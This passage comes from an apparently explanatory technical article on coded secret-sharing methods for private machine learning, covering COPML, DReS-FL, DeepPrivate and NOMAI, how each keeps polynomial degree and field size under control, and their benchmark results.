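Steps 2, 3 and 5 require no multiplication of secrets, because LCC encoding and decoding only add numbers multiplied by public constants. For example, suppose the two blocks are 4 and 7 and the random number is 5, hidden by the lines 4 + 2x, 7 + 3x and 5 + x. The participant at the point 4 should get the LCC share 1 × 4 + 8 × 7 + 3 × 5 = 75, which is 9 modulo 11. The holder at x = 1 has the shares 6, 10 and 6, applies the same weights and gets 104, which is 5 modulo 11. The holder at x = 2 has 8, 2 and 7 and gets 45, which is 1 modulo 11. Both send their results to the participant at 4, who computes 2 × 5 − 1 = 9 without learning the blocks.

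The random blocks must come from an outside provider or from a method for generating shared random numbers.

The degree starts again at K + T − 1 in every step, but the participants can't round the weights in the usual way because nobody sees them. Without rounding, the numbers would soon become too large for any practical field. The participants therefore use a truncation protocol that drops the last bits of a shared number. To drop 21 bits from 3,000,000, the protocol divides by 2²¹ (2,097,152), which gives 1.43, and returns shares of 2 with probability 43% and of 1 otherwise.

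The truncation makes the privacy statistical instead of perfect. Truncation protocols typically reveal the number plus a random mask, which hides the number well only if the mask can be much larger. The field used by So and colleagues has 26 bits and the numbers they truncate have up to 24, which seems to leave little room for a large mask.

### COPML compared with BGW

So and colleagues tested COPML on up to 50 Amazon machines with connections averaging 40 megabits per second. They used it to train models to tell planes from cars in CIFAR-10 (9,019 examples, 3,073 features) and handwritten 4s from 9s in GISETTE (6,000 examples, 5,000 features).

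They compared COPML with BGW and with a 2008 protocol by Beerliová-Trubíniová and Hirt that needs less communication. To make the baselines faster, they split the participants into three groups, each with a third of the data. The baselines then had T = 7, the same as the second COPML setting. The table shows the time for 50 steps on CIFAR-10 with 50 participants.

| | BGW | 2008 protocol | COPML, K = 16, T = 1 | COPML, K = 10, T = 7 |
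|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 918 s | 914 s | 141 s | 240 s |
| Communication | 21,142 s | 6,812 s | 284 s | 654 s |
| Encoding and decoding | 324 s | 189 s | 15 s | 22 s |
| Total | 22,384 s | 7,915 s | 440 s | 916 s |

At equal privacy, COPML was 8.6 times as fast as the 2008 protocol and 24 times as fast as BGW. On GISETTE, its largest speedup over the 2008 protocol was 16.4 times. About 88% of the time saved on CIFAR-10 came from reduced communication, because the baselines' participants have to exchange messages after multiplying secrets. Splitting the data into more blocks saved less time, cutting computing time by a factor of 3.8, close to the expected 10/3.

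COPML's accuracy was 80.45% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.75% for ordinary logistic regression. Both reached 97.5% on GISETTE. So and colleagues also tried a polynomial of degree 3 in place of the sigmoid, but found a straight line good enough.

Both COPML settings need 49 of the 50 participants to finish a step, so only one can drop out. Adding participants allows a larger K or T but increases the encoding work, which So and colleagues expect to cancel the gain on small datasets.

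### Neural networks that square their inputs

Logistic regression has one nonlinear function, while a neural network applies one in every layer. *DReS-FL* (Shao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) avoids approximating these functions by training networks that use polynomials from the start. Each neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU, all weights are whole numbers, and training minimises the squared error.

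Each participant uses LCC to secret-share its dataset with the others. In every round, the server sends out the model openly, and each participant computes a gradient on the same randomly chosen rows of its shares. The server decodes the gradient, updates the weights and rounds them to whole numbers.

The method is meant for participants with very different data. Shao and colleagues sorted each training set by label and divided it among 20 participants, so each participant had examples of only one or a few classes. Each participant had a 50% chance of being absent almost all the time, and otherwise missed at most 10% of rounds on average.

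With two hidden layers and K = T = 1, the server needed 9 results. On average, 9.6 participants were available, and the calculated probability that fewer than 9 were available was 31%. The server leaves the model unchanged in such rounds.

The next table compares accuracy (%) with FedAvg, with a version of FedAvg that corrects for known dropout rates, and with training on all the data in one place.

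| | FedAvg | FedAvg with correction | DReS-FL | All data in one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 96.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 98.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.2 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 89.0 |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 71.5 | 77.1 | 78.0 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 71.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 83.8 | 85.3 | 86.0 | 86.2 |

DReS-FL was more accurate than both versions of FedAvg on every dataset, but it beat the corrected version by less than one percentage point. The correction requires the server to know each participant's dropout rate, and DReS-FL does not need this information. On the last three datasets, an existing image network first turned each picture into 25,088 features, and the participants shared these features instead of the pictures. Those results therefore show that squaring works in a small classifier, but they do not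 test it in a whole image model.

Privacy in these experiments was weak because, with K = T = 1, any two participants can rebuild everyone's training data from their shares. Each participant must also store as much data as the whole dataset. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, that is about 1.25 billion elements, or 10 gigabytes at eight bytes each.

Shao and colleagues point out that the server learns nothing about the data from one participant's result. However, the server decodes a whole polynomial from nine results, so it gets nine numbers for each gradient entry instead of one. The participants upload their results without masks, so the server learns more than it would from secure aggregation.

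### Why deep networks strain the method

Squaring doubles the degree, so after L hidden layers the network's output has degree 2^L in the data, and the squared error has degree 2^(L+1). Differentiating with respect to the weights does not lower the degree in the data, so the gradient also has degree 2^(L+1). The table shows how this affects the number of participants and the size of the field. The last column gives the length of a product of as many 8-bit data entries as the degree allows.

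| Hidden layers | Degree of the gradient | Results needed, K = T = 1 | Results needed, K = T = 10 | Bits for one product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 77 | 32 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 153 | 64 |
| 3 | 16 | 17 | 305 | 128 |
| 5 | 64 | 65 | 1,217 | 512 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 2,049 | 38,913 | 16,384 |

The field has to be larger still, because the gradient also contains weights and adds up many products. A larger field makes every share longer and every multiplication slower. Letting participants take several training steps before they reply makes the problem worse, because each step applies another polynomial to the previous step's result. Shao and colleagues list the depth and the number of local steps as limits of their method.

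Approximating an ordinary activation function with a low-degree polynomial does not avoid the problem, because the degrees still multiply from layer to layer. The approximation errors may also add up, as So and colleagues warn.

### Keeping the degree fixed

Relan, Jiang and colleagues extend COPML to deep networks in *DeepPrivate* by training one layer at a time. They train a network with one hidden layer, freeze that layer, and use its outputs as the training data for the next layer. The participants hold the data, weights and layer outputs only as shares.

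Both the data and the weights are secret, so both count towards the degree. Multiplying the inputs by the first layer's weights gives degree 2, squaring gives 4, and multiplying by the second layer's weights gives 5. The second layer's gradient is the product of the error, which has degree 5, and the squared values, which have degree 4, so it has degree 9. The first layer's gradient also has degree 9.

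To decode its share of the gradient, each participant needs results from 9(K + T − 1) + 1 participants, however many layers the network has. With 100 participants, K + T can be at most 12. Relan and colleagues report a negligible loss of accuracy from the layer-by-layer method and the polynomials, but they acknowledge that other techniques have generally replaced layer-by-layer training. Their protocol also needs a trusted party to supply random numbers, though that party never sees the data.

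Yang and Liu (2026) keep the degree low by using LCC only for the linear parts of their DNA model and leaving the nonlinear parts to a trusted coordinator. This suits a data owner who rents computing power, as in CodedPrivateML, but not a group of owners who don't trust one another. Their system also runs an existing model instead of training one, and the coordinator has to process the attention layers itself.

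*NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) replaces LCC's single round of replies with multiple rounds of communication. Participants hold packed shares and lower the polynomial degree after multiplications, as in BGW, so with K = T = 10, 39 participants are enough for a network of any depth. They also truncate the numbers during the computation, which keeps the field small.

NOMAI divides its millions of participants into small committees to avoid a computation among all of them. Each participant shares its data with the members of one committee, which computes the sum of its members' gradients. The server learns only the total over all committees, and the participants never see the model's weights.

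Sun and colleagues also reduce the number of times that participants have to lower the degree:

- **Convolutions.** A known method called Winograd convolution replaces some multiplications with additions. Computing four neighbouring outputs of a 3 × 3 filter takes 16 multiplications of secrets instead of 36.
- **Rearranging blocks.** Participants can move numbers between blocks in the same message that lowers the degree, so rearranging needs no extra communication.
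- **High powers.** To compute x³, two members hold random numbers a and b that add up to x. Since x³ = a³ + 3a²b + 3ab² + b³, each can compute the powers of its own number alone, and the committee then multiplies secrets only once in sequence. The same works for any power, so better approximations of activation functions become affordable. But the two members must not collude.

In an image-classification test of NOMAI on MNIST, each participant computed for less than 350 milliseconds per training step, or less than 700 with protection against participants who break the rules. Sun and colleagues report that this is about a thousand times faster than POSEIDON, an earlier system that computes on encrypted data, and that NOMAI can support more than a million participants.

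These times cover only computation, but participants must also exchange messages for every layer. The main protocol assumes everyone selected for a training step stays online until it ends. Committees can include spare members to tolerate some dropouts, but staying online for a whole step would still be harder for phones with unreliable connections than sending a single reply.
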